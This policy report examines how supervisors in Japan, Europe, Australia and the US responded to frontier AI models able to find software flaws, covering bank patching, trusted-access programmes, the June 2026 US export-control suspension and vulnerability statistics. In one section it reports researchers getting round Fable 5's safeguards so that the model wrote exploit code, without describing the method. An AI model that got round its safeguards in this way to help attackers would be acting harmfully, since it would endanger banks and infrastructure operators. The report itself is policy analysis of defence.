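The nine measures are a supervisory expectation. The FSA wrote that firms "should" carry them out with their top executives directly involved, but it named no penalty and did not ask firms to submit a plan or to report when they had finished.

The FSA's ordinary powers give banks some reason to follow the May request. An inspector who finds an important system unpatched can treat this as a failure of sound management under the Banking Act, even if the bank disagreed with the request. Directors would also find it harder to defend themselves in court if they had ignored the FSA's written advice. But a bank that considers a voluntary shutdown and decides against it has done what the FSA asked.

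The results are hard to judge because, by early December, the FSA did not seem to have published how many firms had carried out the measures or how much faster they were patching. It may know more from its inspections and private talks with firms.

Cost is likely to limit what smaller banks can do. 髙岡 reported talk of spending several hundred billion yen on countermeasures and suggested that the cost could push more regional banks to merge. *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reported in August that larger banks were working with Google and Anthropic on defence.

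### AI companies in the room

The best argument for the working group is that it included the companies that would do much of the repair work. The FSA lacks the authority over Fujitsu and NTT Data that it has over banks. In the group, banks could tell suppliers how quickly they needed patches and learn how many engineers the suppliers had. This probably improved the measures on contracts and staff shortages, which deal with practical obstacles that a supervisor might overlook.

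Anthropic and OpenAI could instead offer knowledge of what their models could do and when stronger ones might appear. The FSA told firms to consider the developers' activities when deciding their timing, which suggests that upcoming releases mattered to the schedule. Speed was another benefit, as the FSA issued its request only four weeks after Katayama's meeting.

Both companies also had a commercial interest in the outcome. When a developer persuades a supervisor that its model is dangerous, it also advertises the model to banks as a defence. IT suppliers stood to earn more from extra maintenance. Because the discussions are secret, outsiders cannot check who proposed what, or whether a member argued against a measure that would have been expensive for its own business.

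The finished request shows little sign that the AI companies steered it towards their products. The FSA did not tell firms to buy a frontier model. Most of the nine measures would help a bank that used no AI, and the FSA quoted a British government body on the limits of the models. The participation of several competing developers and Japan's AI Safety Institute also made it harder for one company's claims to go unchallenged.

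A better criticism is that all nine measures are for financial firms and none are for the developers. The FSA could hardly have ordered Anthropic to do anything, but the group could have asked developers for voluntary promises, such as advance notice of a model that is much better at hacking. If the developers made any promises in private, banks outside the group can't rely on them. Publishing a short summary of each meeting, without technical details, would have helped outsiders judge whether the arrangement was fair.

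### Extending the approach beyond finance

In *高度自律型 AI の脅威に対するサイバーセキュリティ対策の抜本的強化について* (2026), the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) called for the government to try its approach in finance first, starting with the FSA's group, and then extend the method to other critical infrastructure. The party chose finance for much the same reasons as Katayama, and because attackers often target it. The proposal cited a forecast that openly available models as good as Mythos could appear within a few months.

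In Adnkronos' interview *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"*, Taira, an LDP politician and former cybersecurity minister, said that news of the US government's April discussions with Anthropic and banks had prompted the party to prepare an emergency proposal. He also wanted the prime minister's office to work directly with the White House. This was reasonable, because the companies with the strongest models and much of the software were American.

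The National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy, published a package called Project YATA-Shield ("Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI") on 18 May. The package covered operators in 15 sectors, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*.

The health ministry's summary, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, describes alerts to three groups. Under the alerts, infrastructure operators should treat security as a necessary investment led by their executives, and promptly patch new vulnerabilities or otherwise reduce the risk from them. Government agencies received similar instructions, and the National Cybersecurity Office can audit their progress. Software makers should use powerful AI to remove vulnerabilities before releasing a product, then find the remaining ones early and send customers patches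 quickly.

The alert went to software makers, which the FSA's request to financial firms did not cover. But the package sets no penalty for makers that ignore the alert, and it has no equivalent of the EU Cyber Resilience Act's requirement that makers fix vulnerabilities in their products.

The National Cybersecurity Office and eight other government bodies, including the police, the FSA and the defence ministry, issued the alert to infrastructure operators, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026). They encouraged operators to prepare for attacks and to use powerful AI for defence. Individual ministries then passed the message on. In late May the transport ministry told its operators that a network cut off from the internet is not necessarily safe, a useful warning for railways and airports that have relied on isolation.

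In *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる*, a May review for the Daiwa Institute of Research, 坂本 (2026) found that there was no decisive countermeasure to the new threat, and that companies needed to change their attitude and work faster but take the same basic precautions as before. The government's advice largely supports this view.

### Standards for sixteen sectors

The cabinet revised its AI policy guidelines on 14 July, seven months after adopting them. *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that Mythos was one reason for the revision and that the new text calls for closer work with foreign governments and AI developers to strengthen Japan's defences. Like the AI Promotion Act, the revision relies on cooperation.

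A change that could last longer came on 31 July, when the government's cybersecurity headquarters, which Takaichi chairs, adopted common standards for protecting 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including finance, electricity, water, medical care and ports. The lawyers 清水 and 石川 (2026), in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*, explain that the old system had let security vary between sectors. It also didn't name the companies it covered, so officials struggled to tell whether security was improving.

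Under the new standards, each ministry responsible for a sector identifies the sector's critical operators. The ministry or the sector's industry bodies then add the common requirements to the sector's own safety standards. These requirements include managing vulnerabilities, testing backups and preparing for attacks that AI has made faster or larger. 清水 and 石川 expected the standards to take effect in October after a public consultation.

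How strict the measures are for a given company will depend on its sector. A bank already answers to the FSA's inspectors, while a hospital or small water utility may have less money and be overseen by a ministry with less experience of checking computer security. Naming the operators should at least make it harder for any of them to assume the advice is meant for someone else.

The headquarters also adopted a policy on threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders that ordinary security software has missed. MLex's *Japan adopts threat-hunting policy, cybersecurity priorities* (2026) reports that the headquarters reviewed progress on Project YATA-Shield at the same meeting. The government plans to train operators in threat hunting and give them its analysis of attackers' techniques. Threat hunting suits the problem well because patching doesn't remove an attacker who is already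 in the network.

In August the government published draft guidelines with 150 measures, including cyber insurance, for infrastructure operators, and planned to finalize them by the end of September (Jiji Press, *Japan Shows Steps to Protect Infrastructure from Cyberattacks*, 2026). The list is useful as a reference, but a small operator would still need to know which measures to prioritize.

### The autumn data leaks

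A series of cyber attacks on Japanese companies then exposed large amounts of personal data. Takaichi called ministers together on 26 October and gave them until the end of the following week to produce an emergency plan. Her instructions, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026), brought forward work that concern about AI had encouraged in the spring. Agencies were to use powerful AI to search their own systems for vulnerabilities sooner than planned, and elite specialists were to carry out mock attacks with the same kind of tools.

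Neither Takaichi, in her instructions, nor the FSA, in its later notice to customers, blamed frontier AI for the leaks. The leaks are therefore better evidence of poor defences than of what models like Mythos can do. They also suggest that the spring warnings had not yet reached many companies, or had not changed their practices.

Ministers adopted the package on 6 November and funded it with about ¥10 billion from the government's reserve fund. According to Jxck's breakdown of the finance ministry's figures, ¥4.1 billion was for police equipment, ¥3.8 billion for the security of the Digital Agency's systems and ¥2 billion for using AI to check important government systems. Jxck interprets the first part of the package as a call for everyone to finally do the obvious things properly, such as deleting personal data they no longer need.

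The same day, the FSA warned bank customers in *現下の情勢を踏まえた金融機関利用者へのお願い* (2026) that criminals may use leaked data to write convincing emails in the name of real companies. It asked customers not to reuse passwords and to turn on login checks that resist phishing. These precautions protect individual accounts but can't prevent a break-in at the bank.

At a meeting on 6 November, barely a month after the main cyber-defence law took effect, Takaichi also ordered a study of a legal amendment that would let the government collect more information about attacks on Japan, according to the Prime Minister's Office. She wanted attack reports from core infrastructure operators to reach the National Cybersecurity Office within hours if possible. Ministers will also consider letting the office analyse suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already does for government agencies. That could reveal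 an attack on several banks before any of them noticed the pattern, but it would also let officials see into private networks, and Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications.

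## Who may use the strongest models for defence, and what happens when access is cut off?

The supervisors who told banks to prepare for models like Mythos could not give them access to one. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may use their strongest hacking models through trusted access programmes, which give vetted defenders a model, or functions of it, that others cannot use. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this access as a new source of advantage in an industry where companies used to compete on staff, data and infrastructure. In June 2026 the US government overrode the companies' choices, and defenders in allied countries lost access to a tool that some had only just been promised.

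### How Anthropic chose its partners

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations, most of them American. They included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and about 40 others that build or maintain critical software. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named, although a source told Reuters that Bank of America had also been testing the model from the start.

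*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how Anthropic selected its partners. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

This test makes sense for a small programme, because fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. But it favours software makers and very large institutions. A regional bank with 200,000 customers would be unlikely to qualify, even if its own programs had many flaws that no Glasswing partner would look for.

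European officials objected to being left out. In April Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse, as Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain reported for Reuters. Unnamed sources in the same story, which Cyprus Mail (2026) also carried, expected European banks to get Mythos within days or weeks, but euro-area banks still could not use it in May. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reports that Anthropic declined to attend a European Parliament session on the model on 6 May, citing short notice.

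ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that this gap came from Anthropic's commercial decision about whom to include, not from any law, and that American banks had no right to Mythos either. DORA requires European banks to manage their technology risks but does not entitle them to any particular tool.

### The expansion of 2 June

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. The new group added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies, and more makers of widely used software.

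Anthropic did not publish a list of members. Crisanto and colleagues, citing the Financial Times, name 14 of the newly included countries. Seven are in the EU (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and Australia and Japan are also among them. The known recipients are mostly public bodies and shared infrastructure:

- **Europe:** ENISA and Swift, the Belgium-based network that banks use to send one another payment instructions. The NATO military alliance was also on the list.
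- **Australia:** the government and some private companies. A spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate confirmed this to Information Age, but Anthropic would not name the organisations.
- **Japan:** only the country's inclusion is public.

Neither account names a commercial bank from the euro area, Australia or Japan. Some banks there may have had access without saying so, and Information Age mentions unnamed "financial market operators". Including Swift probably matters more to most banks than including another bank would, because a flaw in Swift's systems could affect thousands of them at once.

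### OpenAI's different method

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Anthropic initially decided which organisations could use Mythos. OpenAI released its main model, GPT-5.5, to everyone in April and used Trusted Access to decide how much hacking help each user could get.

Users must prove who they are and what security work they do. If OpenAI approves them, the model refuses fewer of their requests. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a demonstration of an attack on a published flaw. The ordinary version declines and offers a scanner that detects vulnerable systems, while the version for approved users writes the demonstration. A defender may need such a demonstration to check whether a patch works.

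On 7 May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Approval for the wider programme did not automatically include access to this model. OpenAI said it was meant to refuse fewer legitimate security requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Crisanto and colleagues report plans to extend access to European companies, governments and cybersecurity authorities, and to the EU's AI Office.

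That spring, a defender lost less if OpenAI turned it down than if Anthropic did. A bank that OpenAI rejected could still use GPT-5.5 to review code or explain a flaw, whereas a bank outside Glasswing had no version of Mythos. The disadvantage of OpenAI's method is that it relies on filters to stop the public from misusing a model with dangerous underlying abilities.

OpenAI's programme also suited some defenders better than others, because OpenAI barred approved users from extending their access to customers or other outside users. A company that manages systems for small banks, for example, might need a separate agreement before using the model on their behalf.

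### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach on 9 June, when it released two versions of one new model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had filters that sent risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. The version for Glasswing partners, Claude Mythos 5, lacked some of those safeguards, Anthropic said at the launch.

The arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The rule covered foreign citizens inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with foreign ones. Anthropic's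 other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions were included, among them major companies and government agencies. These institutions' foreign employees could use the model, but foreign organisations could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

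The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a new safeguard. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day absence, but Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign defenders. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organisations and was still working with the government to readmit its international partners. An Australian agency or European company could therefore still lack access to the stronger model after the legal restriction ended. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between the company and the administration a "fragile truce".

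### Why the government acted

The immediate cause was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way round them that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios, the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

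Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the government had acted on its own assessment of the danger of letting the model spread, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He added that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments.

Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them, and every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic also said that the government's testing centre had examined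 the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. But if its tests were right, the directive did little to hinder attackers, who could get the same help from models still on sale. The better argument for the government is that, three days after the release, officials could not know whether the weakness was an isolated mistake or the first sign of a much larger problem, and a short pause would give them time to find out.

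That argument applies much better to Fable 5 than to Mythos 5. Glasswing partners had already passed Anthropic's vetting and were supposed to use the model to find vulnerabilities, so a way around the public version's filters gave them little they didn't already have. Semafor reported a separate concern that might explain the restriction. US officials thought Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Restricting only those partners would have addressed this concern without cutting off ENISA or the Australian government.

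Anthropic's solution was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This also affects defenders, because their work often resembles an attacker's.

The company also began drafting a common scale for such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how much a bypass lets people do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. Governments could use the scale to decide when a weakness justifies cutting off access. By Anthropic's account, the June case would have scored low on the first measure. The scores would be more convincing if someone other than the developer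 assigned them.

### A disputed use of export law

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the models' hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for that worry, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

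The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user in Tokyo who sends a question to an American server receives only the answer, while the model stays on the server. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

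Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's most likely reply, which is that remote use could eventually transfer some of the technology through distillation. In distillation, someone asks a model enormous numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay finds this reply unconvincing because the rules already exclude something similar. Releasing a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled person could reconstruct the source code from it.

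An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Members of Congress also questioned the decision, starting with an 18 June letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) about what the new use of export controls meant for other AI companies. In July Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the directive and said the law did not require them to.

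Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. The order makes review before release voluntary, but his remark gives developers a strong reason to take part. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 to officials and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners on 26 June, which it described as a short-term step. A foreign bank that had planned to use OpenAI if Anthropic became unavailable would have found OpenAI's newest model restricted as well.

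### How Europe, Australia and Japan responded

The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June, while both models were still switched off. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) calls for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models. It argues that giving access only to some kinds of institution or some countries would help split the EU's single financial market and make it less deep and liquid.

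The warning doesn't explain each step of that argument, but it probably works as follows. Suppose French banks can search their systems with Mythos and Portuguese banks cannot. Investors and depositors may then regard the Portuguese banks as less secure and become less willing to lend to them, even if regulators hold both countries' banks to the same standard. The June expansion made this a practical concern, because the countries named included only seven of the EU's 27 members. The ESRB's argument is against uneven access and not simply for a faster rollout, since giving no EU bank access would have treated them all equally.

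It is hard to say who should act, because the European Systemic Risk Board cannot order an American company to serve a Portuguese bank, and the European Commission's powers over AI developers cover the risks of their models, not a customer's right to use them. The practical option was to negotiate with Anthropic and the US government.

The ECB's Elderson had told banks in May that lack of access did not excuse inaction. The June episode did not weaken his case, because banks could fix the problems supervisors had already found without Mythos and could still search their code with weaker models. His position is compatible with the ESRB's, because banks have to do what they can with the tools available while governments try to get them better ones. Access still matters, because even a bank that has fixed every known weakness can't fix a flaw that only an attacker with a stronger model can find.

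The wider problem is sovereign access risk, APRA's term for the risk that a foreign government's decision cuts a firm or country off from an AI model. It differs from ordinary supplier risk because the supplier may be working normally and want to keep serving the customer. Signing up a second supplier, the usual precaution, also helps less. An Australian bank with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI is protected if one company has a technical failure, but a US government decision could cut off its access to both.

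A better plan would combine different kinds of fallback. A bank could keep an older model ready for urgent work, run an open-weight model on its own computers, and make sure its staff can still find and fix flaws without AI. Each would probably be worse than the latest Mythos, but no government can switch off an open-weight model the bank already holds.

Some European companies want a domestic alternative. BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank by assets, is helping the French developer Mistral build a model for cybersecurity, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. This would reduce dependence on Washington if the model were good enough, but if it were much weaker, banks would have guaranteed access to a tool that misses flaws that attackers can find.

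Japan pursued access mainly through its relationships with the US government and the companies. Finance minister Katayama discussed the threat with Bessent in May, and Anthropic sat on the FSA's working group. Japan was then among the countries included in June. These contacts may have helped, given the timing, but Anthropic said it chose partners based on the damage an attack on each could cause, and neither side has published any terms. The directive ten days later applied to allies and rivals alike, so Japan's good relations did not exempt it.

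### How long does a head start last?

The argument for restricting a model is that it gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers can use the model to look for them. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the programme's first weeks. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws at the same time.

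The advantage is temporary. In July, AISI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months. At that pace, an open model equivalent to Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026. AISI estimated a lag of about eight months for leading Chinese models, which would put their equivalent in December. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class between December 2026 and June 2027, possibly without safeguards.

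These dates are projections from past trends, not observations of an open model matching Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that the trends might not hold for so large a jump. Still, all three estimates suggest that the head start from the April model is over or nearly over. Restricting access works only if defenders use the extra months well, and 19 days is a noticeable loss, about 9% to 16% of a four-to-seven-month head start.

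Wider access would let more defenders use that time. Anthropic acknowledged in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. But each additional user with direct access could misuse the model or have their password stolen by someone who would. Vetting many thousands of applicants as carefully as the first 50 would also be slow.

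Anthropic has since tried to avoid this choice by giving people the model's results instead of access to the model. On 21 August it put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches for a person to approve. It also began working with security companies to build the model into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer might receive a list of proposed repairs but could not ask for an exploit.

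This looks like the most promising arrangement for small banks, which rarely have specialists who could direct a hacking model themselves. But Claude Security scans code that the customer owns, and much of a small bank's software belongs to suppliers. Another directive like the one in June, which interrupted the model, could presumably interrupt the product too, so the bank would still need a fallback.

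### Who has access now

By late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had replaced their small initial groups with several levels of access. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic invites security teams to apply for its newest restricted model through the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI now runs Trusted Access under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most security work and a Red tier for authorised attacks and advanced research.

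| Model or service | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | The full model, with safeguards that block risky requests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting | The same model with fewer restrictions |
| Claude Security | Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans | Scans by Mythos 5.2, without direct use of the model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The public | The full model with standard safeguards |
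| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised hacking model |

A bank outside the original Glasswing group therefore has far more options than it had in April. It can scan its own code with Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security and apply to both companies for more access. The developers still decide who gets the least restricted models, though the US government has a part in Anthropic's decisions, since the company said in August that it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration with the government.

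OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion may again favour large institutions over small ones. OpenAI also states that no contract or purchase guarantees approval, so a bank that pays OpenAI may still be refused access to these models.

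## Will faster patching contain the risk?

Authorities in all four jurisdictions want organisations to patch faster. CISA gives US federal agencies as little as three days for the most dangerous flaws, while the ECB, APRA and Japan's FSA have told banks to speed up without setting a number of days. Faster patching would prevent many attacks, but it can't contain the risk alone. Software makers have not yet written patches for many of the flaws AI has found, an untested patch can take a bank's services down, and patching doesn't stop an attacker who has a valid password.

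### Twice as many flaws, and how many attackers use

Publicly known vulnerabilities usually get a number in an international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year.

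These totals count the flaws people have found and recorded, many of which are of little use to an attacker. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, therefore calls the number of fixes in an update a misleading measure. VulnCheck finds that attackers use about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that this share has stayed roughly constant. The share is similar for flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, with known attacks on 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3% (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026).

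If the total number of flaws doubles and attackers still use the same share of them, they should use about twice as many, but the evidence on this is mixed. The web edition of VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports roughly 200 flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. By that measure, a bank's most urgent patching work had not grown by June.

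Google's figures are less reassuring. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines flaws that became public and were attacked in the same period. It counts 141 from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Google evidently uses a much narrower definition than VulnCheck, whose catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, so the trends are more informative than the totals.

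Attackers are also moving sooner. According to VulnCheck, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The time can be far shorter once someone publishes code that demonstrates the attack. Cornelißen cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that, where such code was available, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release. A bank may therefore have weeks to fix an obscure flaw but only hours to fix one with published attack code.

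### Patching was slow before Mythos

The best evidence for faster patching comes from an annual study of data breaches by the American telecoms company Verizon. Crisanto and colleagues report that in the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability and 13% with the misuse of login credentials. This was the first time that unpatched software was the most common way for attackers to get in.

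Verizon also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws CISA considered critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The decline predates Mythos, so frontier models did not cause it. CISA had already singled out these flaws, which suggests that a lack of warnings is not the main obstacle to fixing them.

Verizon gathers its cases from sources including police, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and its own investigators. The percentages therefore describe breaches that somebody detected and reported, across all industries. A bank's figures could be quite different.

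### Flaws that nobody has patched yet

A bank can install a patch only if one exists. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, and the numbers show how much work lies between finding a flaw and fixing it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the position on 2 November:

| What Anthropic counted | Number |
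|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reports that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Checked reports that described a real flaw | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers | 5,087 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the disclosed flaws, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). In May, the dashboard listed 97 of 1,596 as patched, or 6%, according to a passage quoted by Openwall (2026), a security mailing list. The patched share has since doubled, but the number of disclosed flaws without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

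VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure, based on a separate Anthropic ledger that marked only 217 findings as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The dashboard's higher count of 629 fixes suggests that the ledger misses some repairs, so the dashboard is probably the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

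Both counts leave out an important part of Project Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the model on their own products and privately patch what they find. The public backlog is therefore a poor measure of the whole programme. It is still a useful warning about open-source software, on which banks also depend.

Human review slows patching both before and after a flaw is reported. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it has too few people to check its models' findings. Maintainers then have to check the reports they receive, and they don't always agree that the flaw is real. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service as vulnerabilities.

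Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where more people can help to assess and fix them. This sensibly shares the work, but it also lets attackers read the reports. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. That would presumably give maintainers a third of the customary 90 days to patch a flaw before it becomes public.

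### Install the patch now, or test it first?

Once a patch exists, a bank has to decide how much to test it before installing it. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) describes a choice between staying exposed to attack while the bank tests and cutting back on tests, which risks "operational incidents and outages". Because attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours, the ESRB expects "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can strike before a bank has tested and installed the patch.

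Bad updates can do great damage even when no attacker is involved. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

This hypothetical example uses invented numbers. A bank receives a patch for its payment system on Monday, and testing it takes five days. If attackers are interested in the flaw, they have a working exploit after one day, and each further day gives them a 1% chance of breaking in. A break-in would cost €50 million. An outage would cost €4 million, and the patch has a 5% chance of causing one if untested and a 0.5% chance if tested.

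If the bank installs the patch at once, its expected loss is 5% of €4 million, or €200,000. If it tests first, the expected loss from an outage falls to €20,000, but attackers may have four days in which to break in. That adds about 4% of €50 million, or €2 million. The better choice depends on what attackers do:

| Situation | Expected loss if the bank installs at once | Expected loss if it tests first |
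|---|---|---|
| Attackers need three weeks to write an exploit | €200,000 | €20,000 |
| Attackers have an exploit after a day and will use it | €200,000 | €2,020,000 |
| The bank knows only that attackers use 1.4% of flaws | €200,000 | €48,000 |

Testing was clearly right when attackers took weeks to develop exploits. When they are ready within a day, testing costs this bank ten times as much as skipping it. But the bank should still test if it has no reason to think attackers want this particular flaw. With these numbers, it should skip the tests only if it thinks the chance of attackers using the flaw is above 9%.

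The risk of an outage also rises with the number of patches. If each untested patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage, the bank has about a 19% chance of at least one outage in a month with four patches and about an 87% chance in a month with forty. An instruction to patch everything faster could therefore cause the disruption that supervisors want to prevent.

Faster patching should focus on the flaws that pose the greatest risk. CISA's directive to federal agencies bases patching deadlines on four questions: whether the system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers are known to use the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in. Cornelißen recommends that other organisations use the same questions. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*,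 similarly argues for using evidence of attacks and business impact instead of severity scores alone.

This method has two weaknesses. A flaw joins the list of known exploited flaws only after attackers have used it against someone. A bank that always fixes the worst flaws first may also leave minor ones open for months, and the ESRB warns that attackers could chain these together. The ESRB adds that banks assess each flaw individually, so assessment becomes a bottleneck when hundreds arrive at once.

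### Do most attackers need a frontier model?

Sceptics argue that most attackers don't need new flaws or powerful models, because stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws work well enough. In the sources Crisanto and colleagues cite for this view, weak login security and known flaws remain the leading causes of breaches. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher gives the related opinion that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

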